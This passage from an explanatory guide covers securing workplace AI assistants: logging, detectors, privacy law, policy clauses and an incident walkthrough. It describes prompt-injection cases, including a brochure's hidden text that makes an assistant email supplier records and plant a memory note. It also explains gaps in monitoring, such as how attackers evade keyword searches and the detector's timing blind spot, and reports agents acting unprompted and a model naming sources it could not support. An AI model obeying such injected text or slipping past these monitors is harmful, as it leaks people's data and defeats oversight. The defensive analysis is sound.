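- whether they reported the request, and how many minutes it took
- how many harmless events they reported by mistake
- how long the task took.

The analysis should include everyone assigned to the course, even those who never finished it. If only the most diligent quarter finish, their results show the course's effect on diligent people rather than on all the staff the firm paid to train.

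With 500 people in each group, the test would have about an 85% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8.3% would require around 4,500 people in each group. A firm of 1,000 therefore can't reliably detect an effect as small as that of the phishing training in San Diego, but it can find out whether its course has a large effect. Several smaller firms could run the same test and combine their results.

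The firm should repeat the test after about five months. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's gains in security knowledge had disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only a month. The second group must not take the course until the repeat test is over. Both groups should get the same new scenario, because a difference in difficulty could easily outweigh any effect of the training.

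Staff who fail a test should not be punished or put on a list of people who failed. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that the results would not affect their employment. In the later trial by Lain and colleagues, a warning about consequences reduced failures as effectively as training did, but the researchers attribute that benefit to the reminder rather than the threat. CREST warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting incidents, so a threat that prevented a few clicks could also deprive the firm of its earliest warning. Rewards are not an easy substitute, because the same trial found no benefit from offering them for reports.

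The firm should decide before the test what result would justify the course. If failures fall by half and stay down when the test is repeated, the $50,000 in working time may be well spent, particularly where each failure causes additional damage. If only reporting improves, a short lesson and quick replies to reports might achieve the same for less money. If neither improves, the test could still have missed a small benefit, but it would be hard to justify an hour of each employee's time for so little, and the firm would do better to spend the money on limiting what its AI assistants can access.

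## Monitoring use without creating new harms

When an attack gets past both an employee and the limits on the assistant, the firm needs records to detect it and find out why it succeeded. The same records can contain an employee's draft complaint about a manager, a question about an illness, or a password pasted by mistake. The firm therefore has to decide which records would help it detect or investigate attacks and which would mainly expose its staff.

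### What to record

David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, its use of tools and its calls to other software. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and a run of failures may be the firm's first warning.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
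|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked for, and whether the answer fits | Which words the user typed and which came from a paste or a link |
| Sources read | Whether outside text reached the assistant before it acted | Whether that text influenced the action |
| Tool calls, with recipient and file | What the assistant did, and to whom | Who wanted it done |
| Failed and blocked calls | An attacker's trial runs, or an agent trying to get round a limit | Whether the cause was only a broken connection |
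| Permission changes | Access that grew shortly before an incident | Whether the user understood the request |
| Approvals and refusals | Whether a person, a standing rule or software let the action through | Whether the person read the prompt |

Some products already record much of this. For each file or message that Copilot opens, Microsoft's audit log can show the item's sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed it, whether a policy blocked the attempt, and whether software detected an injection in it. A separate flag marks a user's prompt that looked like a jailbreak. These two flags help a security team distinguish an attack that a user typed from one that came in a shared file. But both flags are set by classifiers, and a value of "false" doesn't prove that the text was harmless. In March, Microsoft (2026) warned that prompt abuse exploits ordinary language and may leave no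 obvious trace.

The audit log does not contain the full text of prompts and answers. According to the trade publication TechInformed, Microsoft's guide for investigators directs them to separate tools for that text. Under the guide, which Microsoft (2026) published in June, investigators first establish who used which AI service and when, then what the service opened, and only then assess any alerts in that context.

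Suppose a purchasing manager's AI assistant opened a supplier's brochure and then three rival bids, and software flagged a prompt injection in the brochure. The alert alone could be a false alarm, and opening the bids could be ordinary work. But the assistant opened the bids after the flagged brochure, which is enough reason to call the manager.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that AI agents produce very large logs, and that much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. They recommend recording tool use in a form people can read and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

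### Who caused the action

Suppose the log also shows that the manager's account sent the bids to an outside address. The manager may have asked for that, or hidden text in the brochure may have caused it. The assistant may also have done it unprompted, like the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. An ordinary mail log would show the same entry under the manager's name in all three cases.

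Sometimes the assistant gives bad advice and the employee, rather than the assistant, acts on it. Companies rarely link the record of that action to the conversation that led to it, as Zeltser notes in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*.

A few extra fields would help separate these causes. The first shows whether a person or an agent acted. GitHub, which hosts software projects, marks agents' actions in its audit log and records the session and the person who started the work. Code changes made by its own coding agent list the agent as author and the person as co-author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each change now also links to the full session log.

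Another field records what allowed the action. Anthropic's logs distinguish between a setting, an automatic script, a one-time approval and a permanent approval. They also number events so that an investigator can put them in order. The firm also needs to know whether each part of the user's message was typed, pasted or filled in by a link, but most assistants do not record this.

One action can have several origins. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while the reservation number came from the customer's original request. An investigator of the leaked bids should likewise trace the decision to send and the address separately.

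The log also has to preserve the link between a source and the label the agent gave it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 64 actions from a simulated bank. The agents had been asked to cite their inputs by short labels, such as "in-3". Two language models then read the logs and tried to identify the record behind each citation. In 28 cases, this was impossible without a table matching labels to records.

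When the researchers withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have declined to answer in all 28 cases. It named a source in 26, and 22 of those answers happened to be right. With the table, it gave 24 answers supported by the evidence. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes in either condition, so a firm that uses a model to investigate incidents should check the model's findings with ordinary software where it can. The study covers one simulated environment and did not test human investigators, but a correct guess would still be a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

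If the firm has kept the right records, the leaked bids might be explained as follows.

| What the records show | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The manager typed the address and asked the assistant to send the bids | The manager |
| The address and an instruction to use it appear only in the brochure, and the manager asked for a summary | An injected instruction |
| Neither the request nor anything the assistant read calls for sending the bids | The agent's own choice |
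| The instruction arrived in pasted text or a prefilled link | Whoever wrote that text, though the manager pasted it or clicked |

These remain inferences, because a log shows what the model received but not why it acted. An investigator can't assume that a model ignored text just because the software labelled it untrusted. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* that models respond to such labels but that untrusted text can still influence their actions.

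Rerunning the task without the brochure may not show whether it caused the action either, since an agent can act differently on identical prompts. Yun and colleagues tried this with one harmful action. The agent did not repeat it in two reruns with the suspect text or in two without it, so the test did not show whether the text was the cause. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action. It also found no established guarantee, in the systems it reviewed, that the records had not been altered.

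### Searching for links that plant memories

Microsoft's study of "summarise with AI" buttons, which found 31 companies trying to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories, includes search queries that a security team can run on its own mail. The email query works in three steps:

1. It selects links whose domain contains one of seven names, such as "copilot", "chatgpt" or "claude".
2. It extracts the prompt from the part of the address that fills in the assistant's text box.
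3. It keeps the link if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

A second query searches Teams messages, and a third searches clicks that Microsoft's link protection has recorded. The email query shows who received a link, while the click query shows who opened it. Neither shows whether the assistant stored anything, so the next step is to ask the employee to check the assistant's saved memories.

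Harmless links also match Microsoft's queries because the seven words are common. A colleague might share a link that prompts an assistant to compare laptops by memory, or to summarise a report and cite its sources. Microsoft doesn't report how many harmless links the queries return. Requiring two of the words would remove many of these links, but it would also miss two of the study's seven example prompts, because they contain only one of the words, "remember".

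The search has larger gaps. An attacker can avoid the memory words by writing "always recommend" or using another language. A link shortener hides the assistant's domain, and employees can also reach Copilot through microsoft365.com, which contains none of the seven names. A link that tells the assistant to search a mailbox, as in Varonis's demonstrations, doesn't need the memory words either. The email and Teams queries don't cover buttons on web pages, although web proxy logs or browser history might. Searching links also won't find instructions in a document.

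The queries are still worth running because they use few resources and check only links, so nobody has to read employees' conversations. An analyst can dismiss most harmless matches by reading one sentence.

### Looking for unapproved agents

A firm can't log an agent it doesn't know about. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published an evaluation of Agent Detector, their free program for finding unapproved agents on company Windows computers. The program is designed to scan each machine every hour and never reads prompts or file contents. It checks which programs are connected to known AI services and whether those programs also run commands, and it looks for signs of installed tools in the computer's settings and history. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

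The program relies on the identity of the AI service because behaviour alone is misleading. A script that fetches data from an ordinary website and runs commands can behave exactly like an agent, so a detector that looks only at behaviour cannot tell them apart. Canale and Soulis call such a script a behavioural twin.

The program was tested on one laptop with 12 artificial agents, nine harmless workloads and three other pieces of AI software. The tests were repeated five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

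| Detector, with ordinary user rights | Agents found in most runs | Harmless workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Behaviour rule for common script-running programs | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |

The perfect score overstates how well the program works. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it missed one of them every time. Canale and Soulis also corrected two of the program's rules after seeing earlier results on the same tests. The program raised no false alarms on the nine harmless workloads, but so small a sample is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

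The program's most serious blind spot is timing. Several AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the program identifies them from the computer's temporary record of recently visited domain names. That record expired within five minutes in every test, even when the agent stayed connected. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that has long held one such connection. The program detected another agent, which connected to its provider only occasionally, in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans.

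The program also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the Windows computer, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It cannot detect agents that run entirely in the cloud or on an employee's own phone. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using an unapproved agent, but a positive result is a good reason to ask about it. Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent trial to measure false alarms on real machines. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt ten innocent people at the firm of 1,000, possibly every hour.

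### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the firm's 1,000 employees send 20,000 prompts a day and two of these lead to an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks will raise an average of 1.8 true alerts a day. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, it will raise about 200 false alerts a day, so only about 0.9% of its alerts will be real.

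Investigating those alerts at ten minutes each would take about 34 hours a day, enough to occupy more than four full-time analysts. The analysts would soon tire of the alerts, just as users tire of permission prompts and approve every one. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless prompts.

It is easier to alert only on actions that could do serious harm, such as sending a file to a new outside address or granting access. Suppose 200 sessions a day include such an action, and the detector is as accurate on these as on prompts.

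| What can raise an alert | Attacks a day | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 prompts | 2 | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| 200 high-impact sessions, including both attacks | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 48% |
| 200 high-impact sessions, including one of the attacks | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |
| 200 high-impact sessions, at 50 attacks a year | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2 | 8% |

As the third row shows, this approach misses attacks that only slant a recommendation, because they never reach a high-impact tool call and so raise no alert. The last row uses the earlier guess of 50 competent attacks a year, a tenth as many. About one alert in twelve would then be real, but the team would have only about two to check each day, which is manageable.

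High-impact actions are unusual by nature, so a detector that looks for unusual behaviour may wrongly flag more than 1% of them. The firm should measure this rate on its own records before relying on this calculation.

### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers logs that can be linked to an employee. Canale and Soulis describe the employer's resulting duties for their detector, and the same duties apply to prompt logs. The employer needs a legal basis, typically its legitimate interest in protecting its systems. It may collect only what that purpose requires, must tell employees what it collects, and must assess the impact before monitoring begins if the monitoring is likely to put their rights at high risk. Consent is rarely a valid basis because employees can't freely refuse, so clicking "I accept" on a notice shows at most that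 an employee received the information.

Even sparse records can be intrusive. Canale and Soulis point out that an hourly note of which AI tool is active builds up into a timeline of a person's working day. They therefore treat the retention period and the list of people who may search the records as part of the system's design.

Many European employers also have to involve a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. In France, a business with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its council before introducing staff monitoring. A German employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. The French data protection authority also generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive and expects employers to check for less intrusive methods.

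A German ruling shows how requiring a works council's agreement to monitoring can work against security. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Employees used private accounts in a browser, so the company could not see what they typed, and the court found no monitoring that required the council's agreement. A company account with central logs would probably have required it, although it would have protected the firm's data better.

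In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he had been told in advance how far the monitoring would go. An employer that plans to read prompts should therefore say so, and a general statement that it "may monitor systems" is probably not enough.

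Britain is also bound by that court and has kept its own version of the GDPR. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to explain what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method that works, and assess high-risk monitoring beforehand.

American employers have more freedom to monitor staff. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages, with exceptions for consent and some business purposes, so many employers rely on a written policy that staff acknowledge. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law also limits surveillance of employees who are organising.

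Most of these rules were written for email, phone calls and web browsing. Few rulings appear to address employers' logging of AI prompts, so a firm has to reason from those older cases and get local legal advice.

The security agencies' advice can conflict with these limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring all of an agent's operations, including user prompts and the agent's internal reasoning. An employer can follow most of that advice while monitoring employees only lightly. For example, it can record every tool call without scoring how often each employee uses the assistant.

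### Does monitoring drive use out of sight?

Canale and Soulis argue that blocking tools an organisation can't see pushes staff towards personal devices and other hidden channels, but they did not measure this. They cite a mathematical model in which banning employees' own AI tools left almost as much risk as doing nothing, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about behaviour. Verizon's finding that two-thirds of workplace AI users had non-corporate accounts doesn't show why they chose them.

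Monitoring, unlike blocking, leaves the tool available, but it could still plausibly lead employees to hide their AI use. Those who already hide it because they fear being judged have another reason to do so if their manager can read every prompt. A firm can reduce that incentive by letting only the security team read the logs and barring their use in performance reviews.

A firm could test the effect of logging by introducing it in one randomly chosen group of departments before the rest. If use of the approved assistant fell in those departments but not in the others, some staff would probably have switched to other AI tools. An anonymous survey could help to identify those tools, because company software can't monitor personal phones.

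### How much to log

The firm can store the full text of every conversation, the text of a random sample, or only the assistant's actions. At 20,000 prompts a day, full logging would store five million prompts a year.

| | Full logging | Random 1% sample | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts stored a year | 5 million | 50,000 | None |
| Chance of holding the text of a given attack | Near 100% | 1% | None, but the log shows any tool calls |
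| Finding the cause of an incident | Best | Only if the sample includes it | Partial: a request and an injection may look alike |
| Finding slanted advice | Possible | Unlikely | No |
| Cost to the people recorded | Highest, and a thief could steal everything at once | Lower, but anyone's private question may be included | Lowest, though it still shows when people work |

Sampling is useful for measuring common behaviour. If 2% of prompts contain customer data, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will usually give an estimate between about 1% and 3%, and the firm can remove names before reviewing the sample. Sampling is poor at finding rare attacks. If there are 50 attacks a year, a 1% sample has only about a 40% chance of including at least one.

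Default logging settings differ between AI tools. Spencer Niemi of the software company Elastic writes that Claude Code doesn't log activity until the customer turns logging on, and even then it leaves out prompts and the details of tool calls unless the customer asks for them. Claude Cowork's logs include full details by default once an administrator sets them up. A firm that uses both could be recording far more about its office staff than about its programmers without having decided to.

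For most firms, the best compromise is to log actions for everyone and keep the full text only of sessions that include a high-impact action. At 200 such sessions a day, the firm would keep 50,000 a year, including every attack that tried to send data out or change access. The 1% sample has at least 50,000 prompts, though each session may contain several. The assistant's software would have to hold each conversation briefly and delete it if no high-impact action followed. Two people, at least one from outside the employee's chain of command, should have to agree before anyone reads the text.

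The retention period should reflect how long an attack can stay hidden. Microsoft's search for memory-planting links covers up to 30 days of raw data, but a false note planted in an AI's memory may not influence a decision until weeks after the click, when the record of that click may be gone. The firm could keep its action log for about six months and delete the more sensitive text after a month unless it is needed for an investigation. Six months is close to the 180 days for which Microsoft retains audit records of other companies' AI applications.

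## Writing the policy and responding to incidents

An AI policy turns decisions about access, approval and logging into rules that employees can apply in a few seconds. It also needs a plan for incidents, because some attacks will succeed even when everyone follows the rules. The firm must first choose whether to ban AI tools, approve a list of them, or set rules that vary by type of data and level of access.

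### Ban, approved list or tiers

A ban is the easiest policy to write and understand. It makes sense for a firm that has no contract with a supplier or nobody to manage the settings, and it gives the firm time to arrange both. But staff who want AI will often use it where the firm can't see them. In the Melbourne survey, 44% admitted using AI against their employer's policies. A firm that bans AI also has no approved tool to offer staff instead.

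With a list of approved tools, an employee only has to check whether a tool is on it, and the firm can concentrate on negotiating terms and testing settings for a few products. But a simple list treats every use of a product alike. An employee may use an approved assistant to summarise the payroll file as well as a press release, and the assistant stays approved when someone connects it to a mailbox.

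Tiers match rules to possible harm most closely because the rules get stricter as the data becomes more sensitive or the assistant gains more access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. But tiers require employees to classify their own work, which they may do badly. In *Encouraging Organisational Information Security Incident Reporting*, Ballreich, Volkamer and colleagues (2023) asked 257 people to judge how negligent someone had been in each of nine security lapses. On average, participants matched the researchers' answers in 4.5 cases without examples and 5.2 with detailed examples. They were judging legal categories of negligence rather than data labels, but a firm should still be wary of any policy that requires staff to distinguish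 five classes of document.

A firm can avoid most of the classifying by assigning each approved assistant to a tier. The hypothetical firm of 1,000 might have three tiers. Assistants in the first handle outside documents and have no access to company data. Those in the second read ordinary internal files but need approval to send anything outside. Those in the third work with confidential records and have no web access or outgoing mail. Employees pick the assistant that suits the job, and software enforces the limits.

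### What three governments have asked for

The US House of Representatives has tried several of these approaches. In June 2023 it allowed staff limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and banned the free one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Tighten Grip on AI, Bans Copilot for Staff* reports that staff could use the tool only for research and evaluation, had to keep its privacy settings on, and could not paste in "any blocks of text that have not already been made public".

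In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot. In guidance quoted by GZERO Media (2024), the House's chief administrative officer cited the threat of House data leaking to cloud services that the House had not approved.

The House relaxed the ban about 18 months later. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) reports that 6,000 staff were to get Copilot in a one-year pilot, and that a working group had meanwhile tested ChatGPT with dozens of House offices. The new version came with "heightened legal and data protection", according to PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers*. The House had originally objected to where the data went, so a product with better data protection could meet that objection. A firm that bans a tool should likewise give its reason, say what would change the decision, and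 test alternatives while the ban lasts.

Two other governments have published advice for organisations rather than rules for their staff. Advice from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre covers prompts and approvals, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a technical standard for government bodies that adopt agents.

| Source | Clause | Can an employee apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| US House, before the pilot | Paste no block of text that is not already public | Yes, usually in seconds |
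| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Define which data staff may put in prompts | Not until the employer writes the list |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Require human approval for outside email, permission changes, scripts and data sharing | Yes, because the actions are easy to recognise |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Define what an agent remembers, where it came from, how long it stays and how to delete it | No, this is work for administrators |
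| Digital Transformation Agency | Provide a way to stop an agent quickly and restore the last safe state | No, though an employee should know whom to call |

The House clause is the simplest. It leaves little confidential text in the conversation for an attacker to steal through an injection, but it doesn't keep injections out. Applied literally, the Isle of Man's approval clause would produce an approval prompt for every outside email, but a firm can exempt messages that a fixed rule already controls, such as the accounts clerk's standard payment-status reply.

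### Clauses that staff can follow

The table gives a vague version and a usable version of each of seven essential clauses. The details suit the example firm, and another firm would need its own limits and legal advice.

| Subject | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and accounts | Use AI responsibly. | Use only the assistants on the intranet list, and sign in with your work account. Do not use a personal account for work, even a paid one. |
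| Data | Do not share sensitive information. | You may enter public material and ordinary internal documents. Put contracts and customer records only into the assistant marked "confidential". Never enter passwords, health records or payroll data. |
| Connectors and extensions | Be careful with third-party add-ons. | Install only add-ons from the approved list. To request another, tell IT its name and the job you need it for. IT sets its access and reviews it after each update. |
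| Actions that need a second person | High-risk actions require appropriate oversight. | Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, a supervisor must phone the supplier on the number already on file. No assistant may release payments, delete logs or grant access. |
| Personal use | Reasonable personal use is acceptable. | You may use the assistant for short private tasks, such as planning a trip. Do not connect private accounts. The firm logs private use in the same way as work. |
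| Logging | The firm may monitor its systems. | The firm records what assistants open, send and change, and keeps this for six months. It keeps a conversation's text for one month if the assistant took an action on the high-impact list, or longer for an investigation. Two people must agree before anyone reads it. Managers may not use it to judge performance. |
| Exceptions | Exceptions may be granted where appropriate. | Send the request form to the AI policy owner, who will answer within two working days. Each exception names a person, a tool, the data and an end date within 90 days. |

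Two reasonable employees could interpret any of the vague versions differently. The usable versions name things people can see, such as an account, a type of document or a phone number. The deadline in the exceptions clause also matters for security, because an employee who has to finish a report by Friday won't wait three weeks for permission. The end date stops temporary access from outlasting the project.

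Software settings should enforce the rules wherever possible. The staff policy can then fit on one or two pages, with the settings in a separate document for administrators. The firm should retest those settings whenever a supplier changes the model. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, warns that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version to another. The firm should also review the policy when a product gains a new ability.

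### A reporting rule without blame

The reporting rule might read: "If an assistant does something unexpected, or you think you have shared something you shouldn't have, call the security desk at once. You do not have to be sure. Someone will tell you within 15 minutes what to do. The firm will not discipline you for an honest mistake, but it may if you hide one."

Ballreich and colleagues recommend a single contact point for reporting incidents that people can reach by phone, email or web form, since a damaged computer may rule out some of these. They advise against listing the information a report must contain, because a long list discourages people from reporting. They also suggest using the same procedure for security and data protection incidents, so that employees don't have to decide which kind they have seen.

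The best evidence that blame reduces reporting comes from aviation. Denmark changed its law in August 2001 to make reports of flight safety problems compulsory and confidential, and to protect people from prosecution based on their own reports. Flight safety reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Air traffic reports made up about 24% of the 3,617 reports in 2002, and many were of a kind that people had not submitted before. Denmark made reporting compulsory and removed the threat of punishment at the same time, so the paper can't show how much each change contributed.

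Reporting can also fall when people fear prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reported on the aviation site FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, linked the case to a 50% drop in incident reports. A single before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the drop fits the Danish result.

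The evidence from information security is thinner. CybSafe's *Why disciplining human error doesn't work when it comes to cyber security* (2021) reports that four in ten organisations discipline staff for security errors, most often by informing their line manager. Vumetric's *4 in 10 organizations punish staff for cybersecurity errors* (2020) reports that CybSafe also ran a laboratory experiment and concluded that punishment was detrimental. CybSafe sells security awareness products, so it has an interest in employers choosing education over punishment.

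Ballreich and colleagues tested the wording of a text telling employees that they had a duty to report incidents and that the employer would not sanction anyone who reported their own ordinary negligence. Gross negligence, such as using an obviously weak password, could still lead to sanctions. A firmer legal tone did not make online readers feel significantly worse than a friendly one. A German energy company with about 240 employees then sent the text to its staff. Eight weeks later, 24 people answered a questionnaire, and 15 of them still thought they only had to report incidents above some threshold. The study did not measure whether reporting increased.

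If a promise depends on the degree of negligence, an employee who has just made a mistake may not know whether it covers them. The online participants misjudged nearly half of the scenarios. The firm can instead reserve discipline for conduct that people recognise in themselves, such as stealing data, hiding an incident or repeating a workaround after the firm has provided a suitable tool. ISC2's *Should You Have a No Blame Culture* (2023) takes a similar position, keeping discipline for clearly unacceptable behaviour and using it sparingly.

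Managers may object that careless people will escape consequences. The firm can still coach them or temporarily reduce their access. If it reduces access, it should explain that this is a safety measure and say when the access will return. Otherwise staff will see it as a punishment, and CybSafe lists reduced access among the harsher penalties that organisations use.

Fear can also delay reports higher up the organisation. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to report certain data breaches after becoming aware of them. Rasle's consultation response, *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2022), describes employees at some companies who put off telling senior management because they wrongly believed that this would delay the start of the 72 hours. The policy should tell the security team to inform the data protection officer immediately,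 even if the facts are incomplete.

### An incident, hour by hour

Suppose the firm's purchasing manager asks an AI assistant on a Tuesday morning to summarise a supplier's brochure. At 9:40 the manager notices an unfamiliar message in the sent mail with a list of suppliers attached. The times and numbers in this example are invented.

At 9:45, the manager calls the security desk. The person who answers notes the time and asks the manager to stop the assistant, leave the conversation open and type nothing more. AI Investigations, a website with playbooks for such cases, advises against asking an agent at this stage why it acted, because the answer can contaminate the record and the investigator's memory.

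At 9:50, an administrator cancels the assistant's logins at the mail and file services, because they might keep working after its window is closed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends copying the evidence before containing an incident, whereas AI Investigations puts cancelling the logins first. Cancelling them first is better here because the assistant may still be sending files, and cancelling a login doesn't erase the conversation. The team must still make its copies before it resets the memory or deletes the brochure.

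At 10:00, the team saves copies of the conversation, the model's raw output, the list of files it opened, its actions, its saved memory, its permission settings and the original brochure. The team may not be able to recreate the output later. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for investigations. An analyst who asks another assistant to summarise the brochure could set off the same attack.

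By 10:40 the team knows that the recipient's address appears only in hidden text in the brochure. The attached file contains the names and phone numbers of contacts at 40 suppliers. Twelve of the suppliers are self-employed, and the file includes their bank details.

**At 11:00, the team inspects the assistant's memory and rules.** It finds a new note in the memory with an instruction to send future price lists to the same address, so removing the brochure alone would not have ended the attack. It also finds that the manager once clicked "always allow" for outgoing mail, which explains why no permission prompt appeared. The team copies the note and the permission rule, deletes both, and checks for unfamiliar connectors, scheduled tasks and mail-forwarding rules.

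**At 11:30, the team looks for other exposed users.** It searches for the sender, the brochure and the recipient's address, and finds that 14 employees received the brochure. Four of their assistants opened it, and one besides the manager's sent a file, which was a public price list. The team removes the brochure from mailboxes and shared folders so that no assistant can retrieve it again, and checks the memory of all four assistants. It also blocks every assistant in the firm from writing to new outside addresses until it has fixed the fault. The block will interrupt some legitimate work, so the plan should already name who can order it.

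**At 13:30, the firm decides whom to notify.** Under the GDPR, it must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high, as Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* explains. An attacker could use the bank details and phone numbers for convincing invoice fraud, so the firm decides to notify the authority and to phone the 12 self-employed suppliers that afternoon to warn them. It warns the other contacts too, since a call takes little effort. The price list was already public, so the firm has no breach to report for it.

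The 72 hours run from when the firm becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) takes this to mean having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The firm reached that point at 10:40 on Tuesday at the latest, so its deadline is 10:40 on Friday. Counting from the manager's call at 9:45 would be safer. The firm doesn't need a complete account by the deadline, because the EDPB accepts notification in phases if it explains why the rest is late.

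The 72-hour deadline may change. The EU's member states backed an extension to 96 hours in October 2026, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that no obligation has changed yet. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* notes that the original proposal would also require organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches. For now, the firm should plan for 72 hours. It should also check its contracts and the laws of other countries, including the US, where every state has its own breach notification rules.

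At **16:00**, the security team replies to the manager, explaining what happened and confirming that the report protected colleagues. Because the text was hidden, the team doesn't send the manager on a course about suspicious brochures.

**On Wednesday and Thursday, the firm corrects the control that failed.** The assistant could send a file to an address it had found in an outside document, and a single earlier click had removed the check. The firm replaces that permission with a fixed rule that blocks attachments to addresses outside the supplier record. It tests the rule on a copy of the assistant with invented data and checks that an ordinary supplier email still goes through. It then restores access for a few users before everyone else.

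Within two weeks, the people involved meet to review the timeline, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. They look for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame, and give each correction an owner and a deadline. The Coalition also recommends rehearsing such cases every quarter. A rehearsal would show, for example, whether anyone on duty at 9:50 knows how to cancel the assistant's logins.

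Some incidents occur without anyone sending a file. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) describes a finance analyst who uses an unapproved tool to summarise a news article. The link to the article contains a hidden instruction that makes the summary unfairly negative. The instruction is in a part of the address that the browser never sends to the website, so the site's logs would not contain it. An investigator should therefore keep the original email with the full link. The firm also has to find out who relied on the summary and reopen any decision it affected, which could take longer than the technical work.

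### Measuring whether the policy works

The number of harmful incidents, the most obvious measure, is unreliable in a single firm. If the example firm averages three successful attacks a year, it has about a 5% chance of a year with none, even if it improves nothing. If a new policy halves the average to 1.5, the firm still has a 19% chance of seeing three or more in a year. The firm may also miss some attacks, so better logging could make it appear less safe.

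The number of reports, and the time until the first one, show whether staff use the reporting channel. More reports could mean more attacks or more trust in the security team. Denmark's 75% increase in reports, for example, does not imply that flying suddenly became much more dangerous. The firm can distinguish the two explanations by running exercises, in which it knows how many events there were to report. The firm should never give managers a target for reducing reports, because the easiest way to meet it is to discourage reporting.

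The share of AI use that goes through approved accounts shows whether the official tools meet people's needs. At Verizon's rates, 150 of the firm's 450 regular AI users would use company accounts. If blocking pushed 100 of the other 300 onto their own phones, where the firm couldn't count them, the measured share would rise from 33% to 43% without the firm being any safer.

The firm should also record how long it takes to cut off an assistant's access after a report. The slowest case is more useful than the median for deciding whether the firm needs weekend cover. If the team takes ten minutes in nine incidents and 30 hours in one that starts on a Saturday, the median is still ten minutes. Because timing starts at the report, this measure leaves out any period when the attack went unnoticed.

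The last measure is the share of forbidden test actions that the settings block. It doesn't depend on staff noticing anything, and the firm can repeat the test after every product update. But a perfect score covers only the actions that the testers thought of. If an automated review decides whether to block each action, its failure rate could still be up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, even if it blocks all 20 actions in 20 independent tests. As in the test of a training course, the firm should also include some actions that staff need for their work.
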